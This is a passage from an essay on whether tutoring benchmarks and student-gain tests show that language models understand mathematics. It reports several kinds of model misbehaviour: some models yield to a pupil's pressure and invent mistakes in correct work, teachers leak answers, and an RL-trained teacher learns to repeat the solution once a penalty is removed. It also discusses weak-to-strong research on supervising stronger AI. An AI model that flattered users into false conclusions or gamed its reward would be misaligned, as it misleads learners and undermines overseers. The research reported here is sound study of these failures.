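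The correlation can also be weak because the solving test has become too easy. Macina and colleagues took their problems from GSM8K, which they describe as saturated and contaminated. If every model solves nearly all the problems, the small differences that remain can't predict much about tutoring, even if understanding matters a great deal to it.

### Finding the pupil's mistake

A better way to look for understanding is to separate the criteria that require it from those that don't. Locating the first wrong step, naming the misconception behind it and offering a different valid solution all require some grasp of the mathematics, while encouraging the pupil and withholding the answer do not. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how models respond to pupils with challenging behaviour. The best of 11 models satisfied a criterion in only 55.8% of open-ended cases, but such a low score may be weak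 evidence about whether a model understands the lesson.

Srinivasa and colleagues labelled their criteria by skill. On average, models met 53.7% of the criteria for recognising a student's correct steps and 53.0% of those for recognising incorrect steps. They met 41.9% of those for offering alternative solutions and 32.8% of those for giving examples or analogies. The lower figures don't necessarily show a lack of understanding, because a model may be able to give a good analogy but have no indication that the checklist includes one. Asking it directly for a second solution would show whether it can give one.

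Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, had GPT-4 and GPT-5 try to solve each of 800 problems and separately find the first wrong step in someone else's solution, or report that there wasn't one. The models' assessments were right 34 to 46 percentage points more often on problems they had solved correctly.

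This is weaker evidence than it looks that diagnosis depends on solving, because most of the correct assessments were of correct solutions, which have no error to diagnose. The models recognised 73% to 97% of the correct solutions but located only 5% to 10% of the errors. Models are more likely to solve easier problems, and those problems are also more likely to come with a correct solution, which could account for much of the difference between solved and unsolved problems. The figures for locating errors are probably too low, because the benchmark numbers steps from 0. In one case, GPT-4 correctly described the mistake, a claim that sine is positive in the fourth quadrant, but gave a step number one too high.

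*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a pupil's solution even when they could see a reference solution. In one example, the pupil introduced an unknown x and took six steps, while the reference reached the answer in three without it. Models did much better when given a corrected version of the pupil's own solution. The paper takes this as a sign that solving ability has little bearing on finding errors. But working out how the pupil's method should have continued also takes a kind of mathematical understanding that the final answer doesn't test.

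The leading models of 2026 find simple errors far more reliably. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of connected bars. The models solved 64.5% to 97.0% of the 200 problems. When the researchers inserted a single error into a typed solution, the models identified the faulty step 90.4% to 100% of the time. Finding the step was easier than it sounds because the error was nearly always in step 1 or step 2, depending on its type.

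The models differed much more when the student's work was correct. In this test, the student insisted that the answer was wrong, said that friends, a professor and the textbook all had a different answer, and asked where the mistake was. Gemini 4 Argon rejected correct work on 1.6% of the problems it had solved itself, while GLM-5.3-Flash did so on 50.0%. Solving ability poorly predicted which models would give in. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed 78.0% of the correct solutions, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0% and confirmed 92.5%.

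A tutor has some reason to doubt a solution that a professor and a textbook disagree with. But a tutor who can follow the solution can still say that every step seems right. In nearly all the failures, the model instead declared the work wrong. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask about correct work in neutral terms, so some models may reject correct solutions even without pressure. Still, a tutor that invents a mistake in a solution it could have produced itself isn't basing its reply on why the solution works.

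Most models were also less willing to defend a correct solution when the researchers had written the problem than when it came from a textbook. The gap was 19.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may defend a solution more firmly when they have seen the problem before, as answer-matching would predict. Apostolakis and colleagues mention this possible explanation but did not test it.

### Whether models reason about the learner

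A good tutor also has to work out what a pupil doesn't know. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game that needs no graders, because the researchers can calculate how good each choice is. Mentalizing means reasoning about what someone else knows or thinks.

A learner moves from the top of a network to the bottom, collecting points at each stop. The learner knows only some of the connections and takes the best route among those. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and can reveal one connection. In an example from the instructions, the learner earns 2 points, then 1, then 1, for a total of 4. The second stop also connects to a stop worth 3 points. The learner would have taken that connection if they had known about it, so the teacher can infer that they didn't. Revealing it raises the total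 to 6.

An ideal teacher does this for every set of connections the learner might know. Let K be one such set and V(K) the most points a learner who knows K can earn. The value of revealing a connection x is

U(x) = Σ P(K | the learner's route) × [V(K with x added) − V(K)],

where the sum runs over all possible sets K. The calculation weighs how much x would help each possible learner by how likely that learner is, given the route. A teacher could instead use a shortcut that ignores the learner, such as adding up the points at the two ends of each connection and revealing the one with the highest total. In the example, the shortcut picks the same connection as the ideal teacher, so that choice alone wouldn't show which method a teacher was using.

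Harootonian and colleagues therefore calculated which rule best fitted each model's choices across 40 trials. For most models, including GPT-5, the ideal-teacher rule fitted better than the shortcuts. Human teachers in an earlier study were more mixed. One group reasoned about the learner, while another relied on shortcuts and scored lower. Most models also did worse on the same networks that people did worse on.

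In a second experiment, some models first had to mark three connections the learner probably didn't know. The same exercise had improved people's teaching, even on later networks where they no longer had to do it. Models marked sensible connections, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve, and some taught worse. This may be another case of a model stating something correctly and then not using it. But most models had already scored close to the maximum in the first experiment, so many had little room to improve.

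The good fit doesn't prove that models reason about what the learner knows. Harootonian and colleagues point out that a model could have learned a sophisticated rule that turns routes and points directly into good choices. They suggest testing models on networks where such rules fail and with learners who choose routes differently. For instance, a learner might always avoid the leftmost path, even when it is worth the most points. A teacher who noticed this would stop assuming that the learner didn't know about the path, and would reveal a connection somewhere else.

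## Measuring how much the student improves

In a student-gain test, the teacher's score is the student's improvement. With N questions in each of the tests before and after teaching, the formula is

gain = (correct answers after teaching − correct answers before teaching) / N.

Suppose a pupil gets 40 of 100 fraction sums right before a lesson and 50 right after it. The gain is 10 percentage points whether the lesson corrected ten answers and spoiled none, or corrected 25 and made 15 correct ones wrong. But a tutor who argues pupils out of correct answers may well have a poor grasp of the sums.

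When the student is a language model, researchers add the lesson to its input and ask the questions again, so the student can refer to the lesson as it answers. They can easily run thousands of lessons this way and give every teacher an identical student, which would be impossible with human students.

### An early test with small models

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, ran an early version of this test with two models from Google's Flan-T5 family. The smaller model answered 58% of a set of reasoning questions correctly using its own explanations, and up to 63% using the larger model's. The larger model did steadily worse as the smaller one explained more of the questions to it. Explanations written by people helped more than those written by models.

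We would expect this order if better teaching came from better understanding. But the larger model also had more factual knowledge and solved more of the questions, so almost any difference in ability would have produced the same order.

To guard against answer leakage, Saha and colleagues read up to 100 explanations to check that none stated the answer. In GSM8K, the benchmark that contains the problem about Janet's ducks, a full explanation ends with the answer, so the student received only the first step. For the duck problem, that step might give the number of eggs left after breakfast and baking, and the student would still have to work out how much Janet earns.

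A teacher's score can depend on what the researchers tell it as well as on what it understands. In one experiment, the teacher could explain only some of the questions and chose the ones where it predicted its help would do the most good. When it explained a fifth of them, the student's accuracy rose by up to 7 points if the teacher had the correct answers while choosing, but by only about 2 points if it had to rely on its own answers.

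To test for transfer, Saha and colleagues had a larger teacher, LLaMA-65B, explain ten questions to LLaMA-7B, which then answered new ones. The student's accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%. It rose to 59% when the student saw example questions with answers but no explanations, so the explanations seem to account for less than half of the improvement.

The same teaching skills can also do harm. When the teacher explained the questions where it predicted its help would be least useful, it lowered the student's accuracy to chance. A low or negative gain therefore doesn't show that a teacher lacks understanding, since predicting where an explanation will mislead takes some skill.

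### Ranking models by their students' gains

In *Teach2Eval*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the student-gain test to rank models. They turned 15,000 questions from 60 existing benchmarks into multiple-choice questions, taking the wrong options from weak models' incorrect answers. Twenty-six models then taught four students, each with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. After the student answered a question, the teacher judged the answer and wrote guidance, and the student tried again. They repeated this for three rounds.

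If student j has accuracy P₀(j) at the start and P₃(j) after three rounds, the teacher's score is

¼ × Σ [P₃(j) − P₀(j)],

where the sum runs over the four students. The best teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, raised its students' accuracy by 10.1 points on average, and the worst raised it by 0.9.

Zhou and colleagues compared their ranking with two public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena asks people to vote on which of two anonymous models replied better, and LiveBench uses questions with checkable answers, which its makers update to limit contamination. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The teaching scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena and 0.92 with LiveBench. When the models answered the questions themselves, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.71. In 2026, Zhou, Chen and colleagues published an enlarged version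 with 33 models and reported rank correlations above 0.97 with such leaderboards.

This agreement suggests that the teaching score measures a real ability, but it is not evidence that the ability is understanding. Both leaderboards rank models by their answers, without testing whether a model knows why its answers are correct. If teaching revealed a separate quality that answers may not show, the teaching ranking should sometimes differ from the leaderboards, but a correlation above 0.97 means they differ very little.

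The models in the 2025 study also ranged from 6 billion to 671 billion parameters, and most tests of ability would rank such different models in roughly the same order. From the scores that Zhou and colleagues report, the rank correlation between how well the models taught and how well they answered the same questions is 0.85, so their answering scores alone would predict most of the teaching ranking.

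The better match with the leaderboards may still be partly due to contamination. The direct test used old public questions that some models had probably seen in training, and memorized answers would raise a direct score more than a teaching score. Zhou and colleagues also limited replies to 2,000 tokens, which may have lowered the direct scores of models that reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered only 61.9% of the questions correctly but raised its students' accuracy by 5.6 points, slightly more than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which answered 76.4% correctly. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit on a direct test, but its unfinished solution might still help a student.

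### Whether the teacher could pass on the answer

According to Zhou and colleagues, the teacher sees the question and the student's attempts but not the answer options. (Their sample teacher prompt includes the options, which may be a slip in the figure.) The teacher can still solve the problem and state the answer, and the prompt's instructions allow this by telling it to guide the student "in any way you want". If the teacher writes that Janet makes $18, the student only has to find $18 among the options.

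One of their published dialogues shows both useful teaching and leakage. The problem asks how many cookies four characters have in total, and the student left one character out. After the teacher pointed out the omission, the student reached the correct total of 298 but chose the option that read 318. The teacher confirmed that 298 was right and told the student to look for it among the options. The student did so, and the teacher got credit for a correct answer. The teacher's first comment diagnosed the error, but the score improved only after the second, which required no insight into the student's reasoning.

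Teach2Eval didn't control for answer leakage, so some of a teacher's score may reflect whether the teacher can solve the problem. A direct test would measure that with less effort.

### Training models on the test questions

Another experiment in the same study gives the most direct evidence that teaching can expose answer-matching. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a subset of their questions and randomly chose 3,000 of its correct answers. They deliberately contaminated six models by fine-tuning them on these answers, then tested how well each model answered the questions and how well it taught.

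Most of the models answered better than before but taught worse. Two of the stronger ones, Qwen2.5-32B and Phi-4, hardly changed. These results appear in a plot without exact figures, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

The models' students gained less after the fine-tuning. We would expect them to gain more if the fine-tuning had given the models a better understanding of the questions, so this result suggests that the extra correct answers came from answer-matching. Someone who looked only at the direct scores would have thought the training had improved the models.

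The result also suggests that leakage wasn't the main source of the gains. A teacher that has memorised an answer can pass it on, so if teachers mostly helped by giving answers away, contamination should have made them more effective.

However, the fine-tuning may have made the models worse at teaching for reasons unrelated to what they understood. A model trained on 3,000 finished answers learns to write finished answers, and may become worse at responding to a student's mistake. Something similar could explain why Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised for solving problems, wrote poorly rated replies to pupils in MathTutorBench.

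Zhou and colleagues could have tested this by fine-tuning other copies of the models on answers to unrelated questions. If those copies taught just as badly, the decline would have little to do with memorising the test. They could also have exposed each model to half the questions, as Singh did in LeakScale. If the training damaged how a model teaches, its students should gain less on both halves. If the model learned to match answers, its direct score should rise on the exposed half without a matching rise in its students' gains there.

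The results for the two models that hardly changed are also difficult to interpret. The models may have already understood the questions, so that the answers added nothing, or they may have seen many of the questions before the experiment. The test includes 694 problems from MATH, the benchmark that MATH-500 is drawn from, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of MATH-500's problems from memory. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered more questions correctly than any of the other 25 models in the main study, but ranked only eleventh as a teacher.

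A tester rarely has an uncontaminated copy of a model to compare against, so she would usually have to look for this kind of mismatch between answering and teaching. The mismatch is some evidence of answer-matching, but a model that understands the questions and teaches badly would show it too.

### Teaching a topic without seeing the question

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes it much harder for the teacher to leak answers by never showing it the test questions. It uses questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, each labelled with the topics it requires. The teacher receives only the topics and teaches them in a conversation of up to 30 turns. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then answers the question with the conversation in its input. Each teacher teaches the material three times, and the student attempts each question 64 times after each lesson.

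Li and colleagues also tested the student with a bare list of the topics and no lesson. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent for the three teachers they tested in every subject.

| Subject | No lesson | List of topics only | Taught by GPT-5 | Taught by Gemini 3 Pro | Taught by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.5 | 64.9 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| History | 77.4 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 |
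| Politics | 78.7 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Biology | 78.3 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| Geography | 80.3 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Physics | 71.9 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 67.8 | 66.3 |
| Chemistry | 72.2 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 65.9 |

The mathematics tests included several more teachers, one of which was a copy of the student's own model. The copy raised the student's accuracy by 6.0 points. GPT-5 and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5-mini each raised it by 7.1, and the best teacher, Qwen3-235B, raised it by 7.6.

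The difference between the copy and the best teacher is 1.6 points, or fewer than three of the 166 questions. The repeated attempts give a precise estimate of the student's success on each question, but a different teacher might have done best on another 166 questions. Suppose the effect of replacing one teacher with another varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error, the typical error from having only this sample of questions, would then be 15/√166, or about 1.2 points. A difference of 1.6 points could easily arise by chance, and the half-point between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B would be almost no evidence that one teaches better than the other.

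Even if the differences between teachers are real, they are small compared with the gain common to all the lessons. The list of topics alone raised the student's accuracy by 4.4 points. Lessons from a copy of the student added 1.6 points, and the best teacher added another 1.6. The copy started with the same knowledge of mathematics as the student, so only the last 1.6 points could reflect a teacher's superior understanding. A gain of 6 or 7 points is about as likely from a model with 7 billion parameters as from GPT-5, so it barely helps us tell them apart.

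One possible reason is that the student can't make use of better teaching. Another is that the lessons don't require much understanding. In one published example, the teacher introduces the definition of a function, sets three exercises and praises the student's answers. Thousands of textbooks contain similar lessons, so a teacher could do this well by reproducing a familiar one. Li and colleagues hid the test questions, which limited leakage but also removed the particular mistake that a teacher would have had to diagnose.

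In physics and chemistry, the student did worse after lessons from all three teachers. Li and colleagues suggest that these subjects are hard to teach because students have to apply general knowledge to complicated situations. But the list of topics had already lowered the student's accuracy by about 5 points in each subject before any teaching. Compared with the list alone, GPT-5's lessons raised accuracy by 2.1 points in physics, slightly more than in history. Chemistry was the only subject in which all three teachers' lessons lowered accuracy compared with the list alone, by between 0.4 and 1.1 points.

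These falls may occur because the student answers some questions less well when its input contains a lot of other material, so they don't show that GPT-5 doesn't understand school chemistry. We can learn about the teacher from a gain only if the tests before and after differ in nothing but the teaching, so the list of topics is a better baseline here than no lesson.

Li and colleagues also gave three of the teachers worked example problems to use in their mathematics lessons. The student's gain fell from 7.1 points to 4.1 with GPT-5, from 7.6 to 3.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 7.1 to 2.7 with Claude Opus 4. All three of the lower gains are smaller than the 4.4 points the student gained from the list of topics alone. In the dialogues that the researchers examined, the teachers spent their time correcting the student's work on the examples and said less about the general ideas. A teacher who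 grasps why a method works should be able to use an example to show it, so this result is mild evidence against the teachers' understanding, although other instructions might have led them to use the examples better.

Li and colleagues argue that teaching mainly helps the student use ability it already has. They point out that, without any lesson, the student answered 97.6% of the mathematics questions correctly at least once in 64 attempts. But the questions are multiple-choice, and random guessing among four options would almost certainly produce the right answer at least once in 64 attempts.

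### When a model teaches a copy of itself

In a similar test, Shi, Liang and Xu (2025) had 14 models teach Llama 3.1 70B, and the best teacher was another copy of Llama 3.1 70B. The test, *EducationQ*, used 1,498 difficult multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. The teacher and student each sent five messages per question. The teacher could see the question and the student's reasoning but not the options. The researchers also told it whether the student's answer was right, so it could challenge wrong answers and leave right ones alone.

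The student began with 47.7% of its answers correct. Another copy of Llama 3.1 70B raised this by 11.0 points, compared with 7.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 6.1 for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B and 3.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Llama 3.1 70B also improved models other than itself. When the researchers tried two other students with three teachers on 198 of the questions, it was the best teacher for both. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B by 8.6 points, compared with 4.5 points when a copy of Qwen2.5-72B was the teacher. It raised the accuracy of Mistral Nemo, a smaller model, by 7.1 points, while a copy of Mistral Nemo made no difference. The researchers attribute Llama's results to its questions, which often asked the student to explain why it had taken a step.

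Llama 3.1 70B probably produces its gain by asking questions in a way that leads a student to reconsider. A tutor can have this useful skill without understanding the particular solution. The results would be very strange if the gain measured how well a teacher understands the problems, because Llama 3.1 70B would have to understand them better than its larger relative and better than the student, which is also Llama 3.1 70B.

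Counting corrected and spoiled answers separately shows why the teachers' scores differ. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 200 answers and spoiled 36, while Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected 188 and spoiled 75. Most of the difference in their scores therefore comes from the correct answers that Gemini's student abandoned. The researchers had told Gemini that these answers were right, but it evidently failed to keep the student from changing them.

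Seven educators and one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of teaching dialogues. In each pair, only one dialogue had led to a correct answer. The judges gave the successful dialogues an average of 7.4 out of 10 and the others 6.4, and none of them noticed a teacher directly revealing an answer. The gains are therefore modestly related to what experienced teachers consider good teaching.

Two student-gain tests should also rank teachers similarly if they measure the same quality. Teach2Eval ranked Qwen2.5-72B first of 26 teachers and Llama 3.1 70B tenth, while EducationQ ranked Llama 3.1 70B first and Qwen2.5-72B fifth. The tests use different students, questions and rules, and any of these could explain the disagreement. But someone who used only one test to decide which of the two models understood more could get either answer, depending on the test.

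Testing the teacher's own knowledge separately would help explain such results. In *Can Large Language Models Be Good Language Teachers?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for 13 models that taught Chinese as a second language. The models answered questions on 32 subtopics and questions from certification exams for teachers of Chinese. They also summarised the key points of a topic and wrote lessons for student models, which then took a test. Xu and colleagues judged most of the models promising but found substantial room for improvement.

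Scoring a teacher's knowledge separately from its students' results lets a tester check whether a teacher whose students do badly also has gaps in its own knowledge. But teaching a language is a less demanding test of understanding than teaching mathematics. Much of a language is convention, such as which Chinese measure word goes with which noun, so a student can learn a lot from a teacher that only recites accurately.

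### Trials with human pupils

Trials with people can measure what a student remembers once they can no longer see the lesson, but few have done so thoroughly. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on tutoring by language models and found much less evidence about what people learned than about the quality of the teaching. There was especially little evidence on whether people could use what they learned on new problems or remember it later.

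One of the more favourable trials took place in five British secondary schools in 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, describes how 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 worked through short units of multiple-choice mathematics questions. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, Eedi's website provided either a pre-written hint or an online chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or Google's LearnLM, and a human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it. The table shows how often pupils then answered correctly.

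| Question after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any further question in the unit, including the repeat | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The apparent benefit of tutoring depends heavily on which question the pupil answers afterwards. Human tutors outperformed hints by 26 points when the pupil repeated the same question, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. A pupil can get a repeated question right by remembering what the tutor said about it, so success on the next topic is better evidence of learning.

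LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on the next topic was 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The LearnLM Team estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was really better. The supervisors approved 76.4% of its messages with at most two characters changed, and found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Most of their edits concerned manner. For example, 44% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on.

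These results are stronger evidence of LearnLM's usefulness than of its understanding. The website gave LearnLM the misconception behind each wrong answer and an explanation of it, so LearnLM didn't have to diagnose the mistake, which is one of the parts of tutoring that best reveal understanding. The supervisors could also replace any message that would have exposed a misunderstanding.

Results from other trials have been less encouraging. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly chosen pupils used the learning website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Their results improved only slightly, by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Since these pupils were also practising on Khan Academy, the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement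 came from the tutor.

*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied 148 students in a university discrete mathematics course. Students who got earlier access to an AI tutoring system did better on their homework but not on their exams. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026) reports a larger trial of 2,379 undergraduates in several subjects. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90. The tutor may have explained everything correctly to students who then did less work themselves.

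Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) describes a study that found human teachers more effective than AI tutors. One AI tool in the study struggled to give pupils good feedback. If it struggled because it couldn't find the pupils' mistakes, the poor feedback is more direct evidence about the tool's understanding than low grades would be.

The number of trials is growing quickly. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies with strong causal evidence, and the AI Hub for Education counted 52 in its November 2026 update. Fesler and colleagues concluded that students do better while they have access to AI, but that results are mixed when they work without it. A student-gain test with a language model as the student resembles working with access, because the lesson stays in the model's input during the final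 test.

Some trials also show that students' gains can change when the tutor's understanding stays the same. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students who could use an unrestricted chatbot learned less than students who practised with a textbook and notes. Students whose tutor gave hints learned about as much as the textbook group. GPT-4 presumably understood the mathematics equally well in both versions, which differed only in its instructions and the help it gave.

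In another trial, by Chung and colleagues, Taiwanese students learning Python all had access to the same AI tutor. According to The Hechinger Report, some received practice problems in an order adapted to them, and the others in a fixed order from easy to hard. The students with the adapted order did better, especially those who were new to Python. Someone who scored the tutor by its students' results would have rated it higher in the adapted group, although its knowledge of Python was the same in both groups.

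## Why students can improve under a teacher that does not understand

A student can improve under a teacher that could not have solved the problems itself. Someone may have given the teacher the solution, or the student may already have had the ability and needed only a little prompting to use it. A lesson can also help through its form even when its content is wrong, and a student can pick up a skill from text unrelated to it.

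The possible reasons for a student's improvement depend on whether it only reads the lesson or is retrained on it. In Teach2Eval, TeachBench and EducationQ, the student only read the lesson, and its parameters did not change. In most of the experiments below, researchers retrained the student on the teacher's text and then tested it on new problems without showing it the lesson. A retrained student can't copy answers from the lesson, but retraining can change it in ways that the lesson's meaning doesn't explain.

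### A teacher with the solution in front of it

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes teacher models built at Sakana AI. The 7-billion-parameter teacher receives a problem and its solution, and writes the reasoning that leads from one to the other. During training, another small model acts as the student, and the teacher's reward depends on that student's probabilities.

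One part of the reward measures how probable the solution becomes once the student has read the explanation. For the problem about Janet's ducks, an explanation that works out that 9 eggs are left makes "$18" very probable. But so does an explanation that simply opens with "$18". The other part of the reward penalises this. At each token of the explanation, it compares the teacher's probabilities, computed with the solution in view, with the student's, computed without it. A student who has read only the problem would not expect "$18" as an opening step, so the two sets of probabilities differ sharply there. The size of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ t log(t/s), where t and s are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each possible next token. The whole reward is

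[mean(log p) + 0.01 min(log p)] − 3 × [mean(D) + 0.01 max(D)],

where p is the student's probability for each token of the solution. The minimum and maximum keep the teacher from hiding one baffling step among many easy ones.

When Cetin and colleagues removed the penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution. This made the solution probable to a student reading the explanation, but retraining a student on such explanations lowered its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 6.7%. Testing a retrained student on new problems therefore reveals a kind of answer leakage that would look like improvement in a student that only reads the explanation.

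The results were much better with the full reward. Before it was trained to teach, the teacher model solved only 10% of AIME 2024. A student with 32 billion parameters went from 26.7% to 66.7% after retraining on the teacher's explanations. Retrained instead on explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a model nearly a hundred times the teacher's size, the same student reached 63.3%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem. On two larger tests, the small teacher's student was ahead by two problems out of 500 and three out of 198. Surprisingly, the small teacher's explanations were evidently about as useful as R1's.

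Whether the teacher understood the solutions depends partly on how much explanation they contained. The published examples are full write-ups. One shows how to find the number of sheets of paper needed to print N pages on both sides. The method is to add 1 to N, halve the result and drop any fraction, and the write-up includes the reason, which is that this rounds N/2 up. A teacher given this text only has to follow the explanation and restate it at greater length. These are the first two abilities on Hills's list, so connecting a problem to a given solution does take some understanding, but they are also among the easiest to fake. If the teacher had received only the formula, it would have had to supply the reason itself, which is a harder test.

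In the published figure, the small teacher's account of the printing problem is almost word for word the one R1 wrote, including the same false alarm over halving 5. The figure may contain the wrong text, or the teacher may have been reciting one of R1's explanations, since Cetin and colleagues had fine-tuned it on a sample of them before the reinforcement learning. Reciting one would be lesson-matching in its purest form. The fine-tuned teacher was also useful before reinforcement learning changed it. It wrote 16 explanations of each problem, and students retrained on the ones the reward ranked highest made 90% of the gain that R1's explanations produced.

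The teacher's results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, are stronger evidence that it understands. It was not trained to teach this puzzle and had no R1 explanations of it to copy, yet a student retrained on its explanations did better than a model trained directly on Countdown by reinforcement learning, which solved 50.8%. Still, a teacher that already knows that 5 × 3 + 9 makes 24 can easily write that 9 × 3 − 5 falls short at 22, then present the right combination as if it had just found it. That takes arithmetic and a sense of how a search goes, but not the ability to find the combination.

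Withholding the solution from the teacher would rule out this source of gain, both for students that read and for students that are retrained. When Saha and colleagues made their teacher rely on its own answers to decide what to explain, most of the student's improvement disappeared. A more revealing control would give the teacher a solution with one false step. A teacher that follows the argument should flag that step or fail to explain it, whereas one that only produces plausible links would explain it as smoothly as the others.

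### Drawing out and teaching

A teacher who does not understand the material can still raise a student's score by drawing out an ability the student already has. For example, a parent who has forgotten all about fractions can look at a pupil's answer of 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and ask, "Are you sure?" If the pupil was careless, she may correct her answer to 5/6. Teaching in the narrow sense also raises scores, but it gives the student knowledge or an ability she lacked, so the teacher must have something the student doesn't.

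The best-known experiment on drawing out comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model supervising a strong one as a stand-in. They fine-tuned a model of about GPT-2's ability on correct answers to a task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. This supervisor then labelled new questions, getting many wrong, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on its labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

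(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is GPT-4's accuracy after fine-tuning on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would recover none.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confidence in its own answers. Strong students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. Even without explanations from the supervisor, the student became better than it at the language tasks. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had expected something like this, since the supervisor only needed to elicit capabilities the strong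 model already had.

Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern in students that only read examples. On seven language tasks, they put five examples with the weak supervisor's labels into the student's input. The largest students did about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning on such labels, or better. Drawing out what a student already knows can therefore inflate both kinds of student-gain test. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have been artificially easy in their experiments, because the students' pre-training text included people doing such tasks well. Pre-training text also includes people doing school mathematics and chemistry well, so drawing out is probably just as easy in tests of teaching.

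The result is similar for long mathematical reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) retrained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 examples of R1's reasoning. On a set of Olympiad problems, the retrained student did about as well as the original student with 2 to 16 attempts at each problem and an outside checker picking the best. So the original student could already produce many of these solutions, but unreliably. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and retraining barely helped it.

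Later work on weak supervisors mostly fits this explanation. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong student could answer, and used the student's own answers as the labels for those. This worked better than using the supervisor's labels for every question. Drawing out what the student already knows also has limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the student often did worse than its supervisors when the test questions differed in kind from the training questions.

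Some knowledge may also pass from a weak teacher to a strong student. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 12 pairs of models and found that students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from their supervisors'. They conclude that the supervisor contributes knowledge the student lacks. But the pattern may have another explanation. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) derives that the student's advantage over its supervisor is roughly the amount by which the two disagree. If so, dissimilar pairs might show larger gains even if the supervisor passed on no knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) works out how training on a weak model's signals could bring out a student's latent knowledge, but it assumes that the student has that knowledge.

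As a control, researchers can measure what the student can do without the teacher. They can let it attempt each question many times before the lesson, or give it a lesson that contains only advice to slow down and check its work. In TeachBench, a bare list of topics served as such a control, and it produced more than half of the best teacher's gain in mathematics. To show that a teacher taught something in the narrow sense, researchers would need material the student can't already know, such as an invented rule of arithmetic that the student never applies correctly before the lesson, however many attempts it gets.

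### Lessons with the right form and the wrong content

If a student needs little help to improve, its lessons may not have to be correct. Li and colleagues tested this by corrupting the lessons in different ways. They started with 4,618 pieces of correct reasoning by QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model, in which the model tries approaches, checks results and backtracks. They trained a fresh copy of the student on each corrupted version and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests.

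| What the student was retrained on | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2 |
| Correct reasoning | 66.3 |
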